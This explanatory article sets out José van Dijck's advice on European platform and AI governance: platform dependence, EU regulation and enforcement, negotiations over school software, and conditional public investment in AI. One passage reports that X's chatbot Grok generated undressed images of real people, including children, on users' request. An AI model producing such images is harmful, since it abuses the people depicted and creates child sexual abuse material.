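# José van Dijck's advice on European platform and technology policy

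## The diagnosis and the European model behind the advice

José van Dijck (born 1960) is a Dutch media scholar who advises Dutch and European institutions on how to govern digital platforms, cloud services and artificial intelligence. She became a full professor at the University of Amsterdam in 2001 and is now Distinguished University Professor at Utrecht, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. José van Dijck*. She was president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) from 2015 to 2018 and received the Spinoza Prize, the highest research award in the Netherlands, in 2021. She wrote her best-known book on the subject, *The Platform Society* (2018), with Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal.

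In *Governing digital societies* (2020), an article in *Computer Law and Security Review*, van Dijck asked how European citizens and governments can guard social and cultural values while they depend on platforms with a commercial architecture. Her advice grows out of this question. Much of the current debate frames the issue as digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to decide and act for itself on essential digital matters. Van Dijck answers with a diagnosis of how Europe became dependent and a model of how a European digital society ought to work.

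### How one layer leads to the next

Van Dijck's diagnosis centres on five US companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In *Reflections on creating responsible digital societies in Europe* (2018), she estimated that they had about a hundred "strategic infrastructural platforms", including search engines, app stores, login services, maps, payment systems and cloud services. She calls these services, together with the apps, firms and public bodies that depend on them, a platform ecosystem.

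By van Dijck's figures, 47% of the largest platform companies had their headquarters in Asia, 36% in North America and 15% in Europe. She attributes American companies' dominance in Europe more to their position than to their number, because each owns services at several levels of the technology.

Those levels make up the stack, the layers of digital technology from data centres up to the applications that people use. In a Berlin lecture, van Dijck (2019), in *Europe and responsible platform societies*, drew three of them: digital infrastructure at the bottom, intermediary platforms in the middle, and platforms for particular sectors, such as education or health, on top. Four years later van Dijck (2023), in *Governing public values at European universities*, attached the cloud industry's names to the same drawing:

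- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is computing power, storage and network capacity that a customer rents in someone else's data centre.
- Platform as a service (PaaS) is a set of ready-made building blocks, such as databases and identity checks, on which developers build and run their own programs.
- Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as email or a word processor, that people use over the internet.

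Van Dijck uses the terms more loosely than engineers do. Her bottom layer also includes laptops, cables and satellites, and her middle layer includes Google's search engine, app store and browser, none of which a cloud engineer would call a platform service. This matters little for an argument about ownership, but a university could not use the drawing as an inventory of what it buys.

Several things tie the layers together. Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, took live notes on van Dijck's October 2025 keynote in Bremen. His notes, *Towards a Eurostack of Sovereign Digital Infrastructures Embedding Public Values* (2025), record her argument that each big provider offers a complete cloud environment across all three layers, which users can access with a single ID. The 2018 essay adds the flow of data between services and "envelopment", in which a company brings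 a new group of customers to one side of its platform and uses the revenue to cut the price on another side. Software that schools receive "for free" fits this pattern.

The 2023 slides illustrate this with Google's products for schools. A university's Microsoft account works in much the same way. When a student signs in to read lecture notes, Microsoft's identity service, in the middle layer, checks the password and issues a token that other programs accept as proof of who the student is. The university decides who gets an account and chooses among the security rules Microsoft offers. The token then gives the student access to Word, Outlook and Teams in the top layer, where Microsoft controls the features, the default settings and much of the usage data that the programs send back. The student's files and messages are stored in the bottom layer, in data centres where Microsoft runs the machines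 and can stop the service. Contracts and privacy law limit what Microsoft may do in each layer, but the company still runs the systems.

If the university wants a different word processor, it can easily buy one, but the new program must accept Microsoft's tokens, open files in Microsoft's storage and work with a calendar and a chat service that everyone already uses. Leaving the identity service is harder, because the IT department has to reconnect every application that relies on it, including those from other suppliers. This dependence isn't technically necessary. A university can run its own identity service and link Microsoft's products to it, but that takes staff and money, and public institutions are often short of both.

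In *Rondetafelgesprek Datasamenleving en democratie*, a written contribution to the Dutch parliament in May 2019, van Dijck described schools, hospitals, libraries and broadcasters as minimally equipped to bargain with large technology companies. American primary schools with tight budgets, she wrote, tend to let Google supply their entire digital infrastructure and then get stuck in its data ecosystem. She also considered it common for public organisations to give companies data about individuals and later buy back the algorithmic services made from it.

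The Rathenau Instituut reached a similar conclusion in *From digital dependence to digital autonomy*, warning that society risks losing control over core processes in education, healthcare and public services because it depends on a few very large companies. In *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie*, a message to parliament in April 2026, the institute wrote that there was still no sufficient overview of the Dutch government's dependencies on big technology companies. So the mechanism is fairly easy to show in a single case like the student's account, but nobody has yet measured its extent across the Dutch public sector.

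### An American, a Chinese and a European model

Van Dijck places Europe between an American and a Chinese ecosystem. According to her Berlin slides, corporations own the data and conduct the surveillance in the American ecosystem, and its economic creed is "libertarian capitalism". In the Chinese one, the state does both and the creed is state capitalism. She kept this contrast in her Bremen keynote six years later, where, in Bruns's account, she treated the two systems as ideologically far apart but also as mirror images.

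Van Dijck contrasts both with a European model, which is more a norm than a description of what exists online. It derives from the "Rhineland model", the way countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden balance market, state and civil society (the organisations that citizens run outside government and business). Applied to technology, it means that governments set rules based on shared values, companies work within them, and public and non-profit platforms have a significant role alongside commercial ones. In the 2018 essay, van Dijck conceded that this model would be hard to reinvent for the digital world because the existing architecture follows American market principles.

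The same essay addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley, voiced that spring by the investor Peter Thiel, that Europe regulates American companies out of jealousy and hampers innovation. Van Dijck replied that public values are an economic asset, since a company that loses public trust loses business value. Her evidence was the estimated 35 to 80 billion dollars in market value that Facebook lost after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. This example is weak because Facebook's share price recovered within about two months, so investors evidently did not think the loss of trust would cost the company much. The case for the European model has to rest on democratic grounds, which van Dijck emphasizes most.

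The contrast between the models is too simple as an account of who holds data, because the US government also collects plenty of its own. Erik Schrijvers, a researcher at the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch cabinet, gave an example at a hearing in September 2019. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Parlementair onderzoek digitale toekomst* (2019), he told members that the National Security Agency takes in more data than it can analyse. He was arguing that bulk collection does little for detective work, but his example also undercuts the idea that only companies hold American data.

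The Chinese half has similar problems. The 2018 essay describes private companies under state control, which is not the same as state ownership of data. It also says that the two ecosystems hardly overlap, but then mentions that China's Tencent had bought a substantial part of Spotify, the only European platform in the global top 50. By 2025, Bruns was noting a Chinese push into markets that American companies dominate.

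European governments do not fully fit their role either, because a state that gains control over data will not necessarily use it to protect public values. At the same hearing, Schrijvers cited a 2011 WRR report that he considered still current. It found that Dutch government projects stressed efficiency and security far more than privacy, freedom of choice or the quality of services.

The contrast is better drawn in terms of who can steer technology. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of *Governing the Digital Society*, Van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025) argue that most governments have lost the ability to direct technological development on their own, and name China as an exception. This claim does not depend on who owns which data. It is also compatible with the worry that Washington could use American companies to exert pressure, which has driven the European debate since Donald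 Trump's return to office. That worry only makes sense if corporate and state power in the United States are more closely linked than the Berlin slides suggest.

### Public values and who negotiates them

Van Dijck thinks technology should serve public values, and her list of them has changed over time. In her contribution to parliament in May 2019, she named eight: privacy, security, accuracy, transparency, democratic control, a level playing field, a healthy balance between market, state and civil society, and a fair sharing of collective costs, meaning that technology companies should pay their taxes. Her Berlin slides the following month kept the first five and added fairness, inclusiveness, responsibility and accountability. By 2023 she had added autonomy and sustainability, and taxation no longer had its own entry. By Bruns's account, her Bremen list was close to that of 2023, and she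 remarked that American rhetoric tends to emphasise security and European rhetoric privacy, but that the other values deserve as much attention.

Van Dijck and colleagues acknowledge that the values on this list can conflict, as privacy does with security and fairness with efficiency. Van Dijck does not rank them because she holds that no general ranking exists. She repeatedly says that nobody can buy public values "off the shelf", and argues that each school, city or government has to work out its own priorities, and should do so before it starts talking to a supplier. This is a reasonable view of democratic politics, but it is less helpful to a procurement officer who must choose between a secure American service and a more open alternative with fewer features.

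States, companies and civil society negotiate at several levels. In the 2019 contribution, van Dijck assigned responsibility for the broader values, from democratic control to taxation, to the EU, which she saw as the only counterweight large enough. She argued that municipalities had to learn to negotiate the conditions under which data companies operate in public space. She thought policymakers perhaps neglected the level of individual institutions most.

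Civil society is the weakest of the three parties, mainly because its organisations rarely control any digital infrastructure, as Bruns notes from the keynote, and so have little to withhold or offer in a negotiation. A government can fine a company and a company can change or withdraw a service, but a digital rights group can usually only argue. According to van Dijck's 2019 text, international non-governmental bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, and the World Wide Web Consortium used to play the main part in governing the internet's technical foundations, but a handful of large companies have been taking over the "hard" infrastructure. Expertise is also a problem, and van Dijck wanted public funding for non-profit platforms partly to keep skilled people in the public sector.

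Van Dijck does not always separate civil society from public institutions such as universities, hospitals and broadcasters. The difference matters for the advice because a university has a large budget and a legal department and can join with other universities to demand better terms, while a volunteer group that runs a small social network has no such power. Marleen Stikker, director of the Amsterdam research organisation Waag, took another approach at the same parliamentary round table. Stikker (2019), in *Rondetafelgesprek Datasamenleving & Democratie*, proposed moving from "market versus state" to commons, which are resources that a community manages for itself. On that view, citizens need to own and run some of the technology as well as have a say in decisions about it.

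### The four instruments

By 2025 van Dijck had arranged her advice under four headings. The wording here follows Bruns's notes on the Bremen keynote, not a text she wrote.

- Regulate: the EU sets binding rules, among them its privacy law (the GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Enforcement often lacks money and faces corporate lobbying.
- Negotiate: public authorities press suppliers to comply with those rules. The keynote's example was the use of student data by Google, Microsoft and Zoom, with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot as the next dispute.
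- Invest: governments direct public money towards innovation that benefits people and not only technology companies. The aim is a public "Eurostack" with open standards, portable data and systems that work together.
- Stimulate alternatives: civil society promotes open-source and decentralised tools. Some will fail, and they may never fully replace the large platforms, but they can show that other ways of working exist.

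The Berlin lecture also ended with four tasks for Europe, but two of them, taking a comprehensive approach and articulating values, were preparatory. Both lists include regulation and support for non-profit platforms. In the later programme, negotiation and investment become instruments in their own right, which makes it more practical and more expensive.

The instruments depend on one another. Negotiators have little leverage unless regulators enforce the law. The fourth instrument gives the job of building alternatives to the weakest of the three parties, which can hardly do it without money from the third instrument. Van Dijck also does not treat every alternative as inherently better. In a chapter that van Dijck and colleagues summarise, she and Mathilde Sanders argue that a mix of centralised and decentralised elements may serve public values better than full decentralisation.

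### The record of formal advice

Van Dijck has little confirmed formal advisory work. Her presidency of KNAW began on 18 May 2015 and took three days a week, according to *Ms. José van Dijck* by the Dutch competition authority (ACM). It ended in June 2018. On 21 November 2018 she contributed to a parliamentary round table on the future of the Dutch media. In her written statement, van Dijck (2018) urged public broadcasters to translate values such as diverse programming and accurate information into principles for their algorithms. Her contribution on data and democracy to the home affairs committee followed on 15 May 2019.

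That round table was separate from the hearings of the temporary committee on the Digital Future, which parliament set up on 2 July 2019. No public record shows Van Dijck at those hearings. The programme for 9 September, Tweede Kamer's *Openbare kennisbijeenkomst* (2019), does not list her as a speaker. The programme for 30 September, also titled *Openbare kennisbijeenkomst* (2019), shows that two other academics, Marleen Huysman and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, represented the universities. The committee's final report, Tweede Kamer's *Update vereist* (2020), lists the organisations at its other public hearings, and neither KNAW nor Utrecht University is among them. It also mentions a closed meeting with unnamed academics on 8 July 2019, which Van Dijck may have attended.

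Van Dijck's Utrecht University biography lists no seat on an EU expert group. In May 2025, KNAW interviewed her for *Europe has lost its digital sovereignty, and here's how to reclaim it* as one of the members it was asking how the Trump administration's policies affected Dutch science. The interview is not an academy report. *Naar collectieve digitale autonomie van Nederlandse universiteiten*, a think paper she wrote with her colleague Albert Meijer in a Utrecht University series, sets out her advice to universities in more detail.

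## European platform law, its enforcement and negotiation with suppliers

Regulation comes first among van Dijck's four instruments. She argued for it before the EU passed its present platform laws, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, relied mostly on competition law. In 2017 the Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In July 2018 it fined the company €4.3 billion for making manufacturers pre-install its apps on phones running Android, Google's operating system. In *Reframing platform power*, van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell (2019) start from these two cases and ask what such decisions miss.

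### Power that runs across markets

A competition authority usually defines a market, checks whether one company dominates it and asks whether the company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices or less choice. Van Dijck, David Nieborg and Thomas Poell object to each of these steps.

They think "consumer" is too narrow a word for the people affected. Someone who uses a search engine to follow the news before an election is also acting as a citizen, and schoolchildren who work on Google's Chromebooks in class did not choose them as a shopper would. A regulator who looks at price and choice also learns little about loss of privacy, surveillance or profiling, whose harms may take years to appear.

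Looking at one company at a time hides the links between companies. The Android decision dealt with Google alone, although Apple also bundles its phones, operating system and app store. Supposed rivals also exchange data. In December 2018 the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had for years given Microsoft's Bing, Amazon and Spotify access to users' private profiles, an arrangement that a study of the social networking market could easily have missed.

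Their last objection was that some services are more like infrastructure than markets. Google's search engine handled about 90% of European queries, and Google also ran the advertising systems that many small businesses relied on. Van Dijck and colleagues suggested a "firewall" around such a service. The search engine would have to treat all other services neutrally, including Google's own, and an independent body would oversee its algorithms and use of data. They thought this might be less drastic than breaking up the company. They also noted that legal scholars had called for rules that apply in advance, in addition to fines after the event.

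The article explains well why a fine in one market may leave a company's wider position intact, but it gives regulators no usable test. "Citizen wellbeing" could justify almost any intervention, unlike consumer harm, which is narrow enough for a court to apply. The article also leaves the choice of legal instruments to others. The older method, based on consumer harm, is slow. Google appealed against the Android decision, and the dispute ended only on 2 July 2026, eight years after the decision, when the Court of Justice upheld a slightly reduced fine of around €4.1 billion in *Google Android* (2026).

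### What the DMA and DSA require

In 2022 the EU adopted two laws that set rules for platforms in advance. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) governs the conduct of "gatekeepers", the largest platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' services, combine personal data from different services without consent, or stop app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide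 annual turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services in general, with stricter rules for larger ones. Platforms must let people report illegal content, must act on the reports, and may not show minors advertising based on profiling. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create for society, such as election manipulation or harm to children, take steps to reduce those risks, and undergo independent audits. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

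The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act are also relevant. The GDPR limits what organisations may do with personal data and gives people rights over it. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems based on how risky their use is, and bans a few uses.

The DMA comes fairly close to what van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell wanted in 2019. Its ban on self-preferencing resembles the firewall they proposed, and its limits on combining data address power that a company carries from one market to another. But the law protects consumers and business users, and gives schools or hospitals no special status. It also did little at first about the cloud, so it offered little help to a university that ran on Microsoft's cloud. The Commission named no cloud service in its first gatekeeper decisions in September 2023, and it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services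 only in November 2025.

Van Dijck commented on both acts while they were still proposals. *Governing trust in European platform societies* (van Dijck, 2021), her introduction to a journal issue, described a shift between two models of trust. In the older model, people trust news or medical advice because professional norms and publicly accountable institutions stand behind it. In the newer, they depend on algorithms, personalised data flows and business models that they cannot inspect. As in 2019, she looked mainly to the EU to govern platforms, but judged that its actual impact "remains inadequate", despite the GDPR and the two proposed acts.

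That verdict is weak evidence about the DSA and DMA, which did not yet bind anyone. The gaps she described are a better measure of the two laws. She complained that outsiders could not audit Facebook, Google Search or YouTube, that advertising auctions were secret, and that app developers often could not contest app stores' terms. The adopted texts address much of this. The DSA requires audits, more openness about advertising and access to data for researchers, while the DMA requires fair access to app stores and protects the right to complain to the authorities. The DSA still depends on self-regulation in one important respect, because each large platform writes the first assessment of its own risks.

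Van Dijck also suggested in 2021 that fostering open societies and citizens' ability to judge what deserves trust might be more effective than expanding formal compliance systems. In 2025 she put much more weight on formal rules.

### Democratic digital sovereignty

The later position appears in an article that van Dijck wrote with Natali Helberger and Claes de Vreese, both of the University of Amsterdam. Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025), in *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, responded to technology companies that wanted the EU to delay enforcing the AI Act. They also responded to the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which encourages sectors such as healthcare, transport and agriculture to adopt AI and so create demand for European products. The authors agree that Europe will have no technological sovereignty without such demand, but they argue that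 regulation helps to create it, for three reasons:

- Farmers, doctors, media professionals and others who use AI in their work can trust it more, and spend less effort finding products that are reliable and safe.
- Investors face fewer legal risks.
- Consumers, who expect governments to put their welfare and security above fast innovation, have less to worry about.

The article gives no figures for any of these effects. The first effect is the most plausible, because a small hospital can hardly test a diagnostic system itself and benefits from a check that the law requires of every supplier. The effect on investors depends on clear and stable rules, which the AI Act has not yet provided.

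The authors support simplifying bureaucracy but oppose lowering the protection of citizens and of organisations that use AI. These are harder to separate in practice. A duty to keep records is bureaucracy for the company, but the records may be the only evidence available to someone who wants to challenge an automated decision.

Helberger and colleagues then ask what sovereignty is for. Microsoft and Amazon present it as the ability to store data in Europe, and the Commission's plans, in the authors' reading, favour big technology companies "made in Europe" over American ones. The authors reject both ideas in favour of "democratic digital sovereignty", by which they mean a democracy robust enough to rein in the few companies that have gathered so much technological, economic and political power. In practice this would require several things:

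- AI that uses open protocols, works with other systems and runs on green energy.
- Institutions that can apply AI fairly, and can also decide not to apply it.
- A say for citizens in how AI is introduced, and a right to contest its results.
- Governments and regulators that depend less on the technology they regulate.
- Stronger journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups to hold companies to account.

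The authors claim that replacing an American "hyperscaler", a very large cloud provider, with a European one would not bring Europe any closer to this goal. This is an overstatement. They complain in the same article that American companies use Europe's dependence on them to challenge its laws, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg planned to work with President Trump against foreign regulation. A European provider might abuse its position too, but European courts and governments would have more power over it, and Washington would have less.

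The article proposes a "Continental AI Democracy Action plan" to complement the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan. It would strengthen the institutions that govern AI and enforce existing law, and would encourage innovation that serves society. The article acknowledges that this approach may raise costs in the short term. It names no budget, timetable or responsible body, so the proposal is closer to a set of priorities than a detailed plan.

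### Enforcement up to December 2026

The authors also wanted the EU to apply its existing rules consistently. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and three under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The German Marshall Fund describes the first two DMA decisions, and *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) covers the third. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) covers the case against X, formerly Twitter, and *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) covers two Chinese-founded marketplaces.

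| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Main breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | Stopped app developers from telling users about other ways to pay |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | Offered users no version that needs less of their personal data |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | Misleading paid checkmarks and a poor advertising archive |
| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200 million | Failings over the risks of illegal products |
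| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | Poor assessment and reduction of the risks of illegal products |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | Favoured its own services in search and restricted app developers |

Enforcement under the new laws is faster than under the old method, but still slow. The European Commission opened its Google case in March 2024 and decided it 28 months later. The AliExpress case took equally long, according to the Commission's list of the largest services. Both companies could still go to court. The fines are far below the maximum of 10% of revenue. Google's was about 0.25% of its parent company's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion.

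Changes in conduct matter more than the money. Before the decision, Google had started testing a new way of presenting its own shopping, hotel and flight services, which the Commission called substantial progress. The outcome at X is less reassuring. Jahangir reports that X submitted a plan to correct its breaches and that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found some of the measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X provided clarifications.

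Recent DSA cases also support the doubts about self-regulation. The Commission found that AliExpress had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products. In proceedings against Meta opened in April 2024, it reached a preliminary finding that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements, which stayed largely the same over four annual reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). It also reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Both companies can still reply, so neither finding counts as a breach yet.

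In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to undress people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appeared on the platform. She considers the Commission's investigation a critical test because regulators who can't enforce the law here will struggle to enforce it against content whose harm people dispute.

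The United States has put pressure on the EU throughout. On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened to penalise countries with digital taxes or regulations. Less than two weeks later he raised the prospect of a trade investigation, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a separate competition case. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google again while Washington was preparing new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The threats did not stop enforcement. They may have influenced its timing or the size of the fines, but outsiders cannot observe that.

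In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in asking the EU's General Court to annul its fine. The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to draft laws to protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That a foreign government asks to join a company's lawsuit against a European decision makes Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese's argument that democratic control is at stake look well founded.

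The EU has paid less attention to the advice van Dijck and her co-authors gave on the AI Act. In November 2025, about three weeks after their article, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the act's duties for high-risk AI by up to 16 months and make it easier to train AI on personal data. Companies had reasonably complained that the technical standards they needed were late. But people whom an AI system assesses for a job or a loan would also wait longer for protection, so the package goes beyond the simpler paperwork that van Dijck and her co-authors would accept. But the EU also banned AI "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people, with effect from December 2026.

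### Whether the rules hold back European firms

Critics argue that these laws damage the industry Europe wants to build. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposed the DMA when it was a proposal. Its paper *The Digital Markets Act* (2021) argues that "digital" is a way of reaching customers, not a separate market, so special rules distort competition between online and offline firms. It also predicts that companies will avoid growing into gatekeepers, and that forced sharing will let slower firms copy the leaders' work. It adds that Google might start charging for Android if it could not favour its own apps there.

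Stagnaro and Năsulea (2025) make a European version of the case that covers more laws. In *Digital Revival?*, a report for the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, they argue that the GDPR places a heavy burden on small firms, that the DSA's loose concept of illegal content encourages platforms to remove too much, and that the AI Act uses vague definitions. They add that large platforms have held back new services from Europe, which hurts the businesses and households that would have used them.

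The objection is weakest against the DMA. Its thresholds are so high that few European companies need to worry about crossing them, and Booking is the only European firm among the seven gatekeepers. Some of its rules should help the gatekeepers' competitors. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants and share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search. The data sharing starts in January 2027 and users should notice the Android changes from July 2027, so nobody can yet show that European firms will benefit.

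Stagnaro and Năsulea also argue that fixing Europe's lack of long-term savings and of a major stock exchange should take priority over regulation. They see these problems as a key cause of Europe's lack of leading technology companies. In 2022 companies spent 1.39% of GDP on research and development in the EU, compared with 2.83% in the United States. Stagnaro and Năsulea are still open to stricter regulation, and suggest separating related platform services by law if the DMA has little effect.

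The critics have a better case on the GDPR and the AI Act, because both laws apply to small companies, and large companies can spread the cost of lawyers over far more customers. Simpler forms and clearer guidance for small firms would address much of this complaint, and Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese could accept both changes.

American critics also say that Europe singles out their companies. All three DMA fines went to American firms, but Temu and AliExpress account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines in the table. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, notes that nearly half the companies under the DSA's strictest rules are not American.

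### Negotiating with suppliers

A school needs to know whether it can safely use a particular program, and fines from Brussels do not settle that. Van Dijck's second instrument, negotiation, addresses this through the customer's own duties under the GDPR. A school or university remains responsible for its students' data when a supplier processes it. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk, the institution must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of the privacy risks. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

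Few schools could do this properly on their own. In the Netherlands, two cooperatives do much of it for them: SURF for higher education and research, and SIVON for primary and secondary schools. They commission specialists to read the contract, record what data the software sends to the supplier, compare the two and grade the risks. The cooperatives then ask the supplier to remove the serious risks, and the specialists check its changes. The supplier has good reason to cooperate, because a high risk that remains could make it unlawful for schools across the country to use its product.

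For example, the assessment of Google Workspace for Education, a package of email, documents and classroom tools, found that Google acted as "controller" of the data about how pupils and teachers used the services, which meant it could decide for itself what to do with them. In June 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using the package before the new school year if the problems remained. A month later Google agreed to become a "processor", which may use the data only on the schools' instructions and for agreed purposes. In July 2023 the education minister sent parliament the results of the data protection impact assessment, which also covered Chromebooks.

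Negotiations with Zoom followed the same course. SURF assessed the video service in 2021 and found several high risks. Zoom then changed its contract and software and promised to process European education customers' data in Europe. By early 2022, SURF considered the high risks resolved.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, has been more difficult. In December 2024 SURF advised institutions not to use it, partly because Microsoft did not explain clearly what data it kept about users and partly because the assistant could produce false information about people. A contract that settles how long a company keeps data still cannot guarantee that a language model's answers about a person are true. After talks with Microsoft, SURF lowered its rating of the remaining risks from high to medium in September 2025 and advised caution instead.

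Bruns's notes on van Dijck's Bremen keynote mention a court victory by the Dutch state in this field. The official papers on Google instead indicate that its concessions came from a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the regulator's warning and collective bargaining, without a court ruling. Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a list of questions from parliament's education committee, refers to two 2023 government letters on the matter, both about the DPIA.

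A DPIA deals with privacy, so it does not cover price, closed formats or the supplier's power to end the service. A good result may even increase dependence, since a school that has just received a safer version of Google's software has less reason to leave. A contract also cannot override American law. In the same parliamentary paper, members of the BBB party warned that American law can oblige IT companies to hand data to American institutions, even when the servers are in Europe.

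Negotiators would have more power if their members could credibly threaten to switch suppliers. Members of another party, D66, cited a 2022 newspaper investigation that found three-quarters of all learning data was stored in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. They asked the minister to work out an exit strategy with the institutions and to arrange collective purchasing from European suppliers.

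## Public investment and public digital infrastructure

It takes public money to build the alternatives that would strengthen schools and universities in such negotiations. Van Dijck's third instrument, investment, concerns what governments should demand in return for that money. She answers this in a chapter written with two colleagues at Utrecht University: Fabian Ferrari, who studies the AI industry, and Antal van den Bosch, who works on language technology. The chapter appeared in December 2024 in *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem*, a policy study by Bria, Ryan and colleagues.

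The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) and Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), both centre-left foundations, published the study. In its announcement, *Exploring the EU's path to digital sovereignty amid growing geopolitical challenges* (2025), van Dijck's research programme AlgoSoc describes the study as commissioned by the European Parliament. The study itself mentions only Parliament's financial support and adds that it does not represent Parliament's view.

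### Relentless and conditional computing

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch call the ideology that treats AI as an end in itself "relentless computing". They want to replace it with "conditional computing", in which public money for AI comes with clear conditions on how the technology is developed and used. They warn that Europe's spending may mainly benefit American suppliers such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because Europe has little AI infrastructure of its own. They also think the AI race looks speculative, with huge sums going into computing power that may never earn a proportional return.

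When a government buys chips or a supercomputer, it can require the seller to meet criteria on, say, energy use or open software. It can also attach terms when it lets a company use the machine. The terms suggested for small firms are rules on privacy, non-discrimination and sustainability, and some way of sharing the benefits, such as affordable access to the resulting applications or contributions to public research.

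The chapter applies this idea to three kinds of investment:

- Hardware: the EU is a major buyer of computing equipment, so it can make suppliers meet its criteria before they win a public contract.
- Software: public money should favour openness and transparency. It should also pay for research into alternatives to the "Transformer", the design behind most current language models, and into types of computing that need less energy.
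- Talent: public projects need workplaces where young specialists can learn from experienced ones, because large technology companies attract people with more than high salaries. Start-ups that receive public computing time should serve public interests with it.

The part on talent is mostly about recruitment and contains few conditions. The paper also raises the question of how to enforce conditions but names no inspector or penalty. A rule that start-ups must "share benefits" means little until somebody decides how much they owe and what happens if they do not pay.

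Ferrari and colleagues initially set aside the question of whether Europe should spend more on AI or spend the money elsewhere. But by the end they say that simply scaling up infrastructure investment is wrong, and they argue for fundamental research instead.

### The chapter's cases

The argument against a spending race starts from the EU's "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers suited to AI. The chapter puts the EU's plan at €2.1 billion, including upgrades to nine existing machines. By June 2026, EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, was reporting €2.6 billion invested in 19 AI factories. Elsewhere in the 2024 study, Francesca Bria cites a global data centre plan by Amazon worth $150 billion. The sums cover different things, but doubling the European budget would hardly narrow the gap.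 This supports the chapter's argument that Europe cannot win by outspending American companies. More public computing power could still be useful, since a hospital or a university can do valuable work with far less than Amazon has.

Van Dijck and her co-authors cite LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, as an example of good procurement. It runs on hydropower and uses chips from AMD, whose programming software, ROCm, is open source. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is proprietary, and developers who write for it find it hard to move to other chips. LUMI shows that a large public machine can run on clean energy and open software. But AMD, as they acknowledge, is also an American company, so the US government could restrict its exports just as it could restrict Nvidia's. They also don't quote any contract term requiring hydropower or AMD chips. Northern Europe has plenty of hydropower, and the buyers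 may have chosen it for its price.

Van Dijck and her co-authors cite the British government's investment in the AstraZeneca/Oxford vaccine during the pandemic as an example of conditions on use. They say the government tied its investment to a not-for-profit model, which kept the vaccine affordable. They compare this with a proposal in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, under which small firms would receive public computing power in exchange for equity options or royalties. The comparison is loose, because the vaccine terms kept the price down by giving up profit, while Draghi's model gives the state a share of the profit and so an interest in higher prices. Conditions are also easier to check for a vaccine, which is one product with a price per dose, than for a language model, which can end up in thousands of products.

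The French company Mistral AI ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public EU supercomputer in Italy, but later trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that access to infrastructure alone does not keep a start-up in Europe. That seems right, but Leonardo also runs on Nvidia chips, so Mistral changed its computing provider and not its chip supplier. It is also unclear whether requiring Mistral to stay on public machines would have helped. If the EU had done so without offering enough capacity, the company could have gone to CoreWeave from the start.

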